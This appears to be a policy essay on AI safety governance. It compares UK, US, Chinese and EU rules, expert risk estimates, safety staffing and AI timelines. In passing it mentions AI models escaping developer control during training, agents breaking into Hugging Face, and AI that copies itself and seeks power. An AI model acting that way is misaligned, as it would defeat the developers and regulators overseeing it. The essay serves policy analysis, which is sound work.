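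Since July 2025 the government has also published a chronic risks analysis, which covers slower problems, including AI, that weaken the country's economy, security or way of life. The analysis deals with the medium and long term instead of a fixed number of years, so it is a natural place to consider gradual disempowerment. However, it does not commit any department to spend money or change rules, and it sets no deadlines for ministers.

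A law could give the institute firmer powers. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* (September 2026) listed no such bill. Ministers say officials should regulate most AI where people use it, such as in hospitals or banks. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Kanishka Narayan gave that answer in April when an MP asked about compulsory safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities.

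That approach works for a faulty medical chatbot, because a health regulator can take it out of use, but it does little about a model that escapes its developer's control during training, before anyone has used it. In September, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligence but were exploring narrower measures on national security. The government may have good reasons to oppose a ban, including the fear that development would move abroad, but it is harder to see why it has also put off the limited rules it promised.

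### America's thirty-year question

The US Congress has asked for one of the longest forecasts of AI risk that any government has commissioned. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. It required the homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats, including AI, that could set back civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction. They had to include expert estimates of the total risk from these threats over the next 30 years and say whether it was likely to rise or fall over the next ten.

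The research institute RAND published the assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline in the Act. The assessment covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that the overall danger had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. It expected AI to make some of the other threats worse, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. It also considered the possibility that AI could weaken governments or leave people without control. RAND was very uncertain about AI because nobody knew how quickly the technology would advance.

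The Act requires officials to follow the assessment with a plan for keeping people alive through a catastrophe, and to test that plan in an exercise. It gives nobody power over AI developers, and it requires a new assessment only every ten years. That interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes, but it means officials may have no legal duty to update RAND's assessment of AI until the 2030s, even though RAND prepared it before AI agents could do much useful work.

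Rules made by American presidents have been much less durable. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration kept the American counterpart of Britain's institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 Trump issued his own order on advanced AI and security, which another president could revoke just as easily.

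On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported it under the headline "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord could be useful if an auditor finds a problem and publishes it, or if directors hear bad news that managers would have kept from them. But it is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and the companies or the next president could drop it without anyone's permission.

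State laws are harder to undo. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, though developers must register from November 2026. Illinois passed a transparency law, SB 315, in 2026. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This definition covers a disaster caused by a model that escapes its developer's control, but not a gradual loss of political influence, however large, that involves no single incident.

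Congress could still override the states. Trump told the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and OpenAI has proposed a national system that would replace them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a California think tank, found that OpenAI's proposal describes the override of state law in far more detail than how to measure danger, where to set the thresholds or who would do the assessments. If Congress overrode state law before settling those details, the state duties could disappear years before the national ones worked.

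### China's dates

Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, and Xi Jinping has had no term limit as president since 2018. If elections were the main cause of short-term planning, one might expect China to plan much further ahead for AI safety.

China publishes targets for AI years in advance. A 2017 national plan set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and similar tools to exceed 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent society" by 2035. The 2017 plan also promised a first set of AI laws and ethical rules by 2025. China has since introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and chatbots, but the government dropped a general AI law from its yearly legislative programme in 2025.

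Chinese officials take extreme AI risks seriously in policy documents. In 2024 a standards committee under the internet regulator published an AI safety framework that covers the possibility that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. A second version followed in September 2025. Both are guidance, and neither specifies a capability at which a developer would have to stop. So the Chinese government, like OpenAI, has set target dates for AI capabilities but not for safety. This suggests that the absence of elections does not by itself lead to long-term planning for safety, although China is also in the competition with the United States that American developers cite.

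The United States and China agreed in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, to open a channel for AI incidents, begin regular talks and hold the next exchange by November. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called them an AI dialogue. The channel could prevent one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. It depends on both leaders being willing to answer, since no treaty obliges them to, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

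### What international panels can see

Governments that cannot agree on rules for AI may still be able to agree on the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, summarises the research without recommending policies, which makes it easier for rival governments to take part. The reports come out about once a year, but the team added two short updates in late 2025 because the field was changing too quickly for that schedule.

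Governments consider what AI might be able to do by 2030 if progress slows, continues or accelerates. Looking further ahead would probably not produce a more useful forecast, because nobody has a theory that predicts how dangerous AI will be from the amount of computing power used. Climate scientists can project temperatures for 2100 because they understand how much a given amount of carbon dioxide warms the planet, and their main uncertainty is how much people will emit. A panel of experts can still identify which AI outcomes would be irreversible and which early signs officials should watch for, even if it can't predict when those outcomes would occur.

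The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and report each year to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the findings. The panel cannot tell countries what to do or compel companies to share information, and it cannot study military AI. The exclusion of military AI could matter a great deal, because an AI arms race is one plausible route to catastrophe. At the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for human control of AI as its use spreads in warfare and surveillance, according to Kyler in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*.

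Unlike a national agency, neither panel can be abolished by one newly elected government. Their members can also repeat an unpopular warning for years, but they depend on others to act on it, and any country can decline to do so.

### Is legislation too slow for AI?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks AI may reach that stage in only a year or two if current trends hold, and that even governments' recent steps are at least a year behind.

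The Centre for Future Generations cites estimates that each year developers use four to five times as much computing power to train models and make algorithms about three times as efficient. Together, these changes multiply "effective computing" by 12 to 15 a year. The last column of the table below shows how much it would have grown at that rate while each set of rules was pending.

| Rules | First draft | Start | Time taken | Growth in effective computing |
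|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim rules on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months | 2–3 times |
| EU AI Omnibus | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months | about 6 times |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 12–15 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 90–140 times |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 months | 3,500–7,200 times |

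Capability does not rise in proportion to computing power, so the last figure does not mean that AI became thousands of times more dangerous while the EU debated the AI Act. Legislators can also sometimes use what they learn during a slow process. The Commission's first draft had no rules on systemic risk from general-purpose models, but legislators added them in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown why they might be needed.

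The times also make some of the faster laws look more impressive than they are. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024, so the state took nearly two years from its first attempt to pass a law. Chinese regulators could issue their rules without going through a legislature, and the rules were mainly meant to control what chatbots say.

The Omnibus is the most revealing case because the same institutions that spent over three years on the AI Act amended it in eight months. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that they separated the amendments from a larger package and rushed them through to beat the original deadline of 2 August 2026. They finished six days early. Postponing a duty is easier than designing one, and many companies wanted the delay. But legislators also added a ban, which the Commission had not proposed, on AI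 systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, so a new restriction on AI against a harm that voters could see took roughly a year.

Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political work, argues in Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) that politicians usually follow voters and "will move very quickly if they see voter sentiment on it". On this view, the delay comes from legislators waiting for the public to care before they start work. If the public starts to care only after the first visible harm, and that harm is irreversible, even a quick response would come too late to prevent it.

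Amodei is right about Congress, which had passed no law on frontier safety when he wrote, but his claim is too strong for legislatures in general. Europe and California have both produced rules on AI in a year or less. In Europe, the slowest part came after the vote, when officials had to write standards, appoint authorities and hire people who understood the technology. The same problem could affect Anthropic's proposal for a government agency to test frontier models and block dangerous ones, as the US aviation regulator does with aircraft. Even if Congress passed that law quickly, the agency might have nobody qualified to run the tests.

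### Bind early or leave room to adapt?

Amodei used to favour waiting before passing detailed AI laws. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or escape control, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their tests, so that legislators could write better-aimed rules later. He now thinks it is time to write those rules. His change of mind illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to control by the time they are clear.

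The best argument for adaptive rules is that officials will make mistakes. The European Commission has called its thinking about AI agents "only preliminary", although agents broke into Hugging Face. The Centre for Future Generations warns that the AI Act may be premature and may commit institutions to rules based on wrong predictions of how AI will develop. It wants governments to hire more technical experts, update their rules faster and plan with specific numerical forecasts.

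Governments usually keep a law up to date by scheduling reviews, but the reviews have to be frequent. Under *Article 112* of the AI Act as first passed, the European Commission considers each year whether to add to the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. Broader reviews follow in 2028 and 2029 and then every four years. At the pace cited above, effective computing would grow at least 20,000-fold in four years. The Omnibus has also made the first broad review less useful. That review is due by 2 August 2028, eight months after the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin and on the same day as the duties for high-risk systems in products, so the Commission will have little experience to judge.

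Every review also gives companies a chance to lobby, which EDRi and its partners fear. A rule that expires unless legislators renew it will lapse when they are busy or divided. A rule that stays in force until it is repealed is better protected, because its opponents have to persuade legislators to act. They can still succeed, as they did in 2026 when they won a delay to Europe's duties for high-risk AI.

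Supporters of early binding rules often appeal to precaution. Kyler, an environmental campaigner, wants developers to prove that a system is safe before they use it, instead of leaving the public to prove that it is dangerous. Taken literally, this would stop almost any new technology, since nobody can prove that a system will never cause harm. It is more persuasive to require precaution only for harms that can't be corrected afterwards. Congress created America's modern aviation regulator in 1958, two years after a collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people, and has been able to improve the rules after later crashes. Regulators would have to act before extinction or lock-in happened, because afterwards people would be either dead or unable to change the rules.

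Early rules also have practical advantages. Companies that expect a rule can design for it, and an agency that starts recruiting now may have enough experts in three years. Rules also become harder to pass as companies grow richer and more people depend on their products. But a bad early rule may burden small developers while leaving the most dangerous work unregulated, and a rule in one country may push that work to another.

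The two approaches can work together if legislators put the duties and powers in law and leave the technical details to rules that are easier to change. Europe has partly done this. The AI Act requires developers to manage systemic risk, while the code calls for methods that are at least "state of the art". This standard rises as research improves, with no need for a new vote. The Commission can also change the computation threshold on its own, although the European Parliament and member states can object.

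A government that copied this arrangement would probably set some of its first thresholds badly, but it could correct them within months. Building a team that can test frontier models takes years, so a government that waited for better evidence before starting would still be building its team when the evidence arrived.

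## Do AI developers and governments share a short-horizon bias?

Short-horizon bias may explain why a government waits while AI advances or why a developer presses on, but the government may instead doubt the danger, and the developer may fear its rivals. To call either of them biased, we need evidence that it accepts the harm as serious, could justify the sacrifices needed to reduce it, and fails to act because the benefits would come after its current leaders have left.

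### The odds each side gives

Several leaders of AI companies say they take the danger seriously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some of their statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a civilisation-wide disaster at 10% to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

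Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied sceptics' suspicion that such talk was a marketing stunt. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes him comparing his two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race". Coxon had just quit in protest, so his account may be harsher than his colleagues' would be.

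AI researchers in general are worried too. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the fourth round, which the group carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%. A quarter of them put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

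People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions assumed an existential threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the group assigns different wordings at random, and that all three versions of the extinction question produced a median of 5% or 10% that year. This addresses the wording of one question, but not who chose to answer. The latest round probably also has too few people from frontier developers, who publish less in those venues than they used to. And people who are expert in building AI may not be expert in judging its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had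 little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports lower numbers for a narrower question. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI experts and forecasters with strong records about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. People could lose control of their future without a tenth of them dying, so the two surveys don't contradict each other.

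Even with rapid progress, the median expert places about 90% of this century's risk after 2030. A government that expected to leave office in 2030 and considered only the risk before then would ignore most of it.

Nobody seems to have asked a broad group of national officials for their probability estimates. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023. It identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which asked 690 local officials about uses such as driverless cars and surgery. Of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 227 gave their type of employer, and only 12 of those worked for a government.

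We therefore have to infer what governments believe from their documents and speeches, which conflict. The US Congress ordered a study of threats that could cause human extinction, and Chinese guidance covers AI that seeks power, but Donald Trump has dismissed the idea of guardrails. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in September that if the people developing AI are clear, officials should be too. She invited the leading developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to control the pace, according to Dima's *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie. Se cere o pauză* (2026).

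### How much goes to safety

Developers do not publish how many people they employ on safety. When the companies declined to help with her March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. The figures appear in Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

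Glass.ai may have counted too many people, since it included temporary fellows and outsiders who hunt for bugs. It also probably missed staff whose public profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but gave no figures of their own. The share of staff working on long-run risk may be lower than 3%, because the count includes people who work on ordinary harms, such as chatbots that damage users' mental health.

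Safety's share is somewhat higher when measured by computing power. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports Anthropic's statement that it devotes between 6% and 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task. Monitoring mostly catches misbehaviour by models that are already running, so little of this may go towards controlling much more capable ones. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* instead uses an AI model to classify each company's research outputs by title. But companies have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret, which would make safety look like a larger part of their research than it is.

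The shares may also be out of date. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after moving dozens earlier. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff at the company in March, so if that count was roughly right, the latest transfer alone would nearly double it.

Comparable figures for governments are even harder to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US public investment in AI at $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, and British commitments in 2024 at $454 million, but these totals cover all kinds of AI. The yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute equals almost a fifth of the 2024 commitments at $1.30 to the pound, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different years and categories.

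A low share may still be the right amount, depending on how far the danger would fall with more money or time. A six-week delay would surely cost Anthropic less than six weeks of revenue, or about $8 billion at its third-quarter rate, because the company would keep selling its existing models. Even at $8 billion, using the US government's usual value for a life, the delay would be worthwhile for society if it lowered the chance of all Americans dying by one in 500,000. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more should find a reduction that small easy to believe, unless it expects a more careless rival to use the six weeks to get ahead.

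### What an outsider can see

| Sign | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Stated belief | Amodei has given odds of 10–25% for a catastrophe; Altman and Musk also call the danger grave; Zuckerberg sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown | US law and Chinese guidance cover extreme AI risks; Trump dismisses guardrails; officials publish few odds |
| Planning dates | OpenAI aims for an automated researcher by March 2028 but gives no date for solving alignment; most safety thresholds concern the next model or two | China has adoption targets for 2030 and 2035 but none for safety; the EU asks developers for plans 6–12 months ahead; RAND looked 30 years ahead for Congress |
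| Spending | Glass.ai counts about 3% of staff at four companies; Anthropic reports 6–12% of computing for monitoring | Britain spends about £66 million a year on its institute; comparable shares are lacking |
| Conduct when costs fell due | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, then delayed training without an incident; OpenAI paused training after one | The EU postponed its high-risk duties but kept those on frontier models; Britain put off its promised law; California and New York passed theirs |
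| Who answers afterwards | Shareholders can lose only their stake; courts and insurers could not collect after extinction | Most ministers would have left office; voters rarely reward a disaster that didn't happen |

AI developers and governments both set dates for what they want AI to do, but seldom for making it safe. The causes could differ between the two.

### How soon is advanced AI?

A short planning horizon may be the right one if the danger is close. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. It defines that arrival as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group's timelines had shortened slightly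 again, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update whose title says an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, looks likely in 2027 "after all".

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives such agreement an 80% chance, so the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%.

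These forecasts are 22 years apart partly because they predict different things. An AI system could replace every programmer at one company without outperforming 90% of lawyers. The same panel expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and its superforecasters expect this by 2028. A question's wording can make an even bigger difference. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers' median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Nobody has fully explained the 56-year difference.

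A planner has to account for how long its safeguards take to prepare. The security measures in the earlier example take three years to build, so a developer that needs them by mid-2028 should have started in mid-2025, while one that needs them in 2050 could wait until 2047. The EU's AI Act took 39 months from first draft to entry into force. A law that takes as long would have needed a first draft by spring 2025 to be in force by mid-2028.

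If advanced AI arrives in 2050, governments could train a generation of inspectors and negotiate treaties before then, and a plan that stopped in 2028 would miss most of the useful work. If it arrives in 2028, they should concentrate on what they can finish within eighteen months, such as tests, emergency powers and better security. Anyone unsure which date is right should start the slow work now and spread the rest out. Even the panel that expects slower progress gives a large chance of an early date. *Introducing LEAP* reports that its average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, although a critic in the same discussion thinks the organisers misreported the answers.

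People who expect superintelligence soon can still plan for the long term. AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the earliest, has published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that recommends what the US and Chinese governments should do over fourteen years. In it, they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If superintelligence could determine who holds power for centuries, a developer needs some view of what should happen after it arrives.

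Short timelines also make it harder to accuse developers of short-horizon bias in the strict sense. If Coxon is right that people at these companies think AI could kill everyone by 2030, the chief executives who pay for precautions would themselves benefit from them. They might still take the risk because they fear their rivals, hope for enormous gains, or know that most of the loss would fall on other people. Those motives differ from impatience, though they may be worse. Short-horizon bias is easier to suspect in a minister who expects AGI around 2050, since her successors would get the benefit of anything she did now.

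### What would competition look like?

Developers released new frontier models in November, two months after Amodei and Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists Claude Fable 5.2, two versions of GPT-6.2 and two Google models. The releases are weak evidence of motive, because a company would have released these models if it feared its rivals or if it didn't care about the future.

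How developers respond to rules that would also bind their rivals is more informative. On 30 November, Amodei called for a law with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, limits on AI that improves itself, and regulators who could block the training, internal use or release of dangerous models, including Anthropic's. This is consistent with competition limiting the company's caution, though Anthropic gives up little by calling for a law until Congress acts.

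Other developers do worse on this test. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that the AI industry was pushing for a federal law to override state AI legislation, and that Meta and a group called Leading the Future had super PACs (political funds) to influence the outcome. A state law binds every developer it covers, so competition among them is a poor reason to oppose it. But fifty different sets of rules could be costly to follow, and no American law binds Chinese developers. A company that offered to accept strict national rules in exchange for overriding state laws would have a stronger case than one that wanted only the override.

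Another test is whether companies neglect precautions that wouldn't slow them down, since competition can't explain that neglect. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as blaming culture as well as rules. A company can improve its culture whatever its rivals do, though one resignation can't establish what thousands of employees think.

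Governments also compete, and a minister may fear that strict rules would send developers abroad. But that fear does not explain why Britain has not given the AI Security Institute a legal basis and a secure budget. Doing so would cost little, leave developers' duties unchanged, and make the institute harder for a future minister to close.

### When waiting is a gamble

Officials who expect better evidence next year may be right to wait for it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous. Safeguards would cost £20 billion and certainly work. Without them, a dangerous system would do £1 trillion of permanent damage. The government can pay for the safeguards in the first period or wait. If it waits, researchers will establish by the second period whether the system is dangerous, and the government will pay only if it is. But if the system is dangerous,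 there is a chance q that the damage becomes irreversible before the researchers finish.

Acting now costs £20 billion. The expected cost of waiting, in billions of pounds, is

0.1 × [q × 1,000 + (1 − q) × 20] = 2 + 98q

If there is no chance of the evidence arriving too late, waiting costs £2 billion on average, compared with £20 billion for acting now. If the chance is 50%, waiting costs £51 billion. The two options cost the same when the chance is about 18%. A government can therefore care as much about the future as its critics do and still disagree with them about when to act.

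Early action may also fail. Suppose safeguards designed today have only a 50% chance of working, but the government can replace them in the second period if the damage is not yet permanent. Acting now then has an expected cost of 21 + 49q, which makes it the lower-cost choice only when q is above about 39%. This threshold would be higher if the government could not replace the early safeguards.

The value of q depends heavily on when advanced AI arrives. Very little is likely to become irreversible next year if it arrives in 2050, but if it arrives in 2028, a year may be most of the remaining time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that waiting for stronger evidence could make mitigation impossible if capabilities leapt suddenly.

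Waiting is a reasonable strategy only if the government uses the time to learn. Britain is doing so by paying researchers to test models, although it has set no date for deciding what to do with the results. US law allows a ten-year gap before the next version of RAND's assessment, which is far too long for learning about AI. Officials who say they need more evidence but don't fund its collection probably have another reason for waiting.

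### Do they fail in different ways?

Developers and governments may have different faults, with developers acknowledging the danger but proceeding anyway, and governments doubting it or waiting. Much of the record fits this explanation, but both have also done things that don't.

Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei called the delays costly and considered six weeks substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a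 few months apart.

This short delay is the clearest case so far of a developer giving something up for safety before anything went wrong. It came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the pressure to please investors might have been strong. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but shareholders evidently did not punish the company for the delay, so it would have trouble blaming them if it refused to delay again.

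The delay is small compared with Anthropic's recent speedup. METR, which examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year with a complete six-week halt would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. The actual halt is only partial, because other research continues. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January, but he says that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

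Some governments have also acted early. In May 2026 the White House blocked wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #167*. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed two days earlier, the median expert gave only a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order did not meet that condition because it came after the release, but it was still quick and forceful. However, both US measures dealt with a danger that officials could already see, and neither required them to look beyond their own term. The EU's rules on loss of control are better evidence of foresight, since legislators agreed on them before any model was able to escape its developer.

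Voters may be less of an obstacle to action on AI than politicians think. In a six-country poll for Politico, about half of adults wanted to suspend further AI development to reduce the risks, from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% of likely voters supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans. People find it easy to support a pause in a survey that doesn't mention what they would lose. Even so, these polls don't support the claim that voters would never allow action on AI.

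### How strong is the case against each?

There is strong evidence that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI accept that the danger is serious, and weaker evidence that Meta's do. There is moderate evidence that these companies could afford to do more, since Anthropic has just done so and its shares rose. But the case that a short horizon holds them back is weak. Competition explains Anthropic's conduct better, especially now that it has asked for rules strict enough to stop its own work. Competition explains less about companies that oppose rules that would apply to everyone, and it does not explain a poor safety culture. Short-horizon bias may contribute at those companies, but so may ordinary self-interest, which can be just as dangerous over any time horizon.

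The evidence that governments accept the danger is mixed and varies by country. The case that they could do more at a justified cost is strong, because testing teams are cheap by the standards of public spending and take years to build. There is moderate evidence that elections and budgets hold governments back, but most of it comes from floods, pensions and debt, and very little from AI. Britain is probably the best candidate for short-horizon bias. Labour promised binding rules for a handful of companies and has put them off without saying what evidence it is waiting for. Fear of losing investment could also explain the delay, so I rate the case for bias as moderate for Britain and weak to moderate for governments in general.

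The number of safety staff, the dates of plans and the votes for a law are on record, even if some counts are rough. Readers have to judge for themselves what motives lie behind them and when advanced AI will arrive. The arrival date determines whether a short plan is prudent or negligent. A reader who expects AGI around 2050 has more reason to criticize developers and governments for planning only a year or two ahead. If an automated coder is likely in 2028, the length of their plans is less worrying than how little they will have finished by then.

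In January, Anthropic has to decide whether its safety work is good enough to start training, and its decision will provide some new evidence. If it waits longer while its rivals keep releasing models, neither short-horizon bias nor competition will explain the delay very well. If it starts on time, outsiders will learn little unless it also publishes the standard it had to meet.
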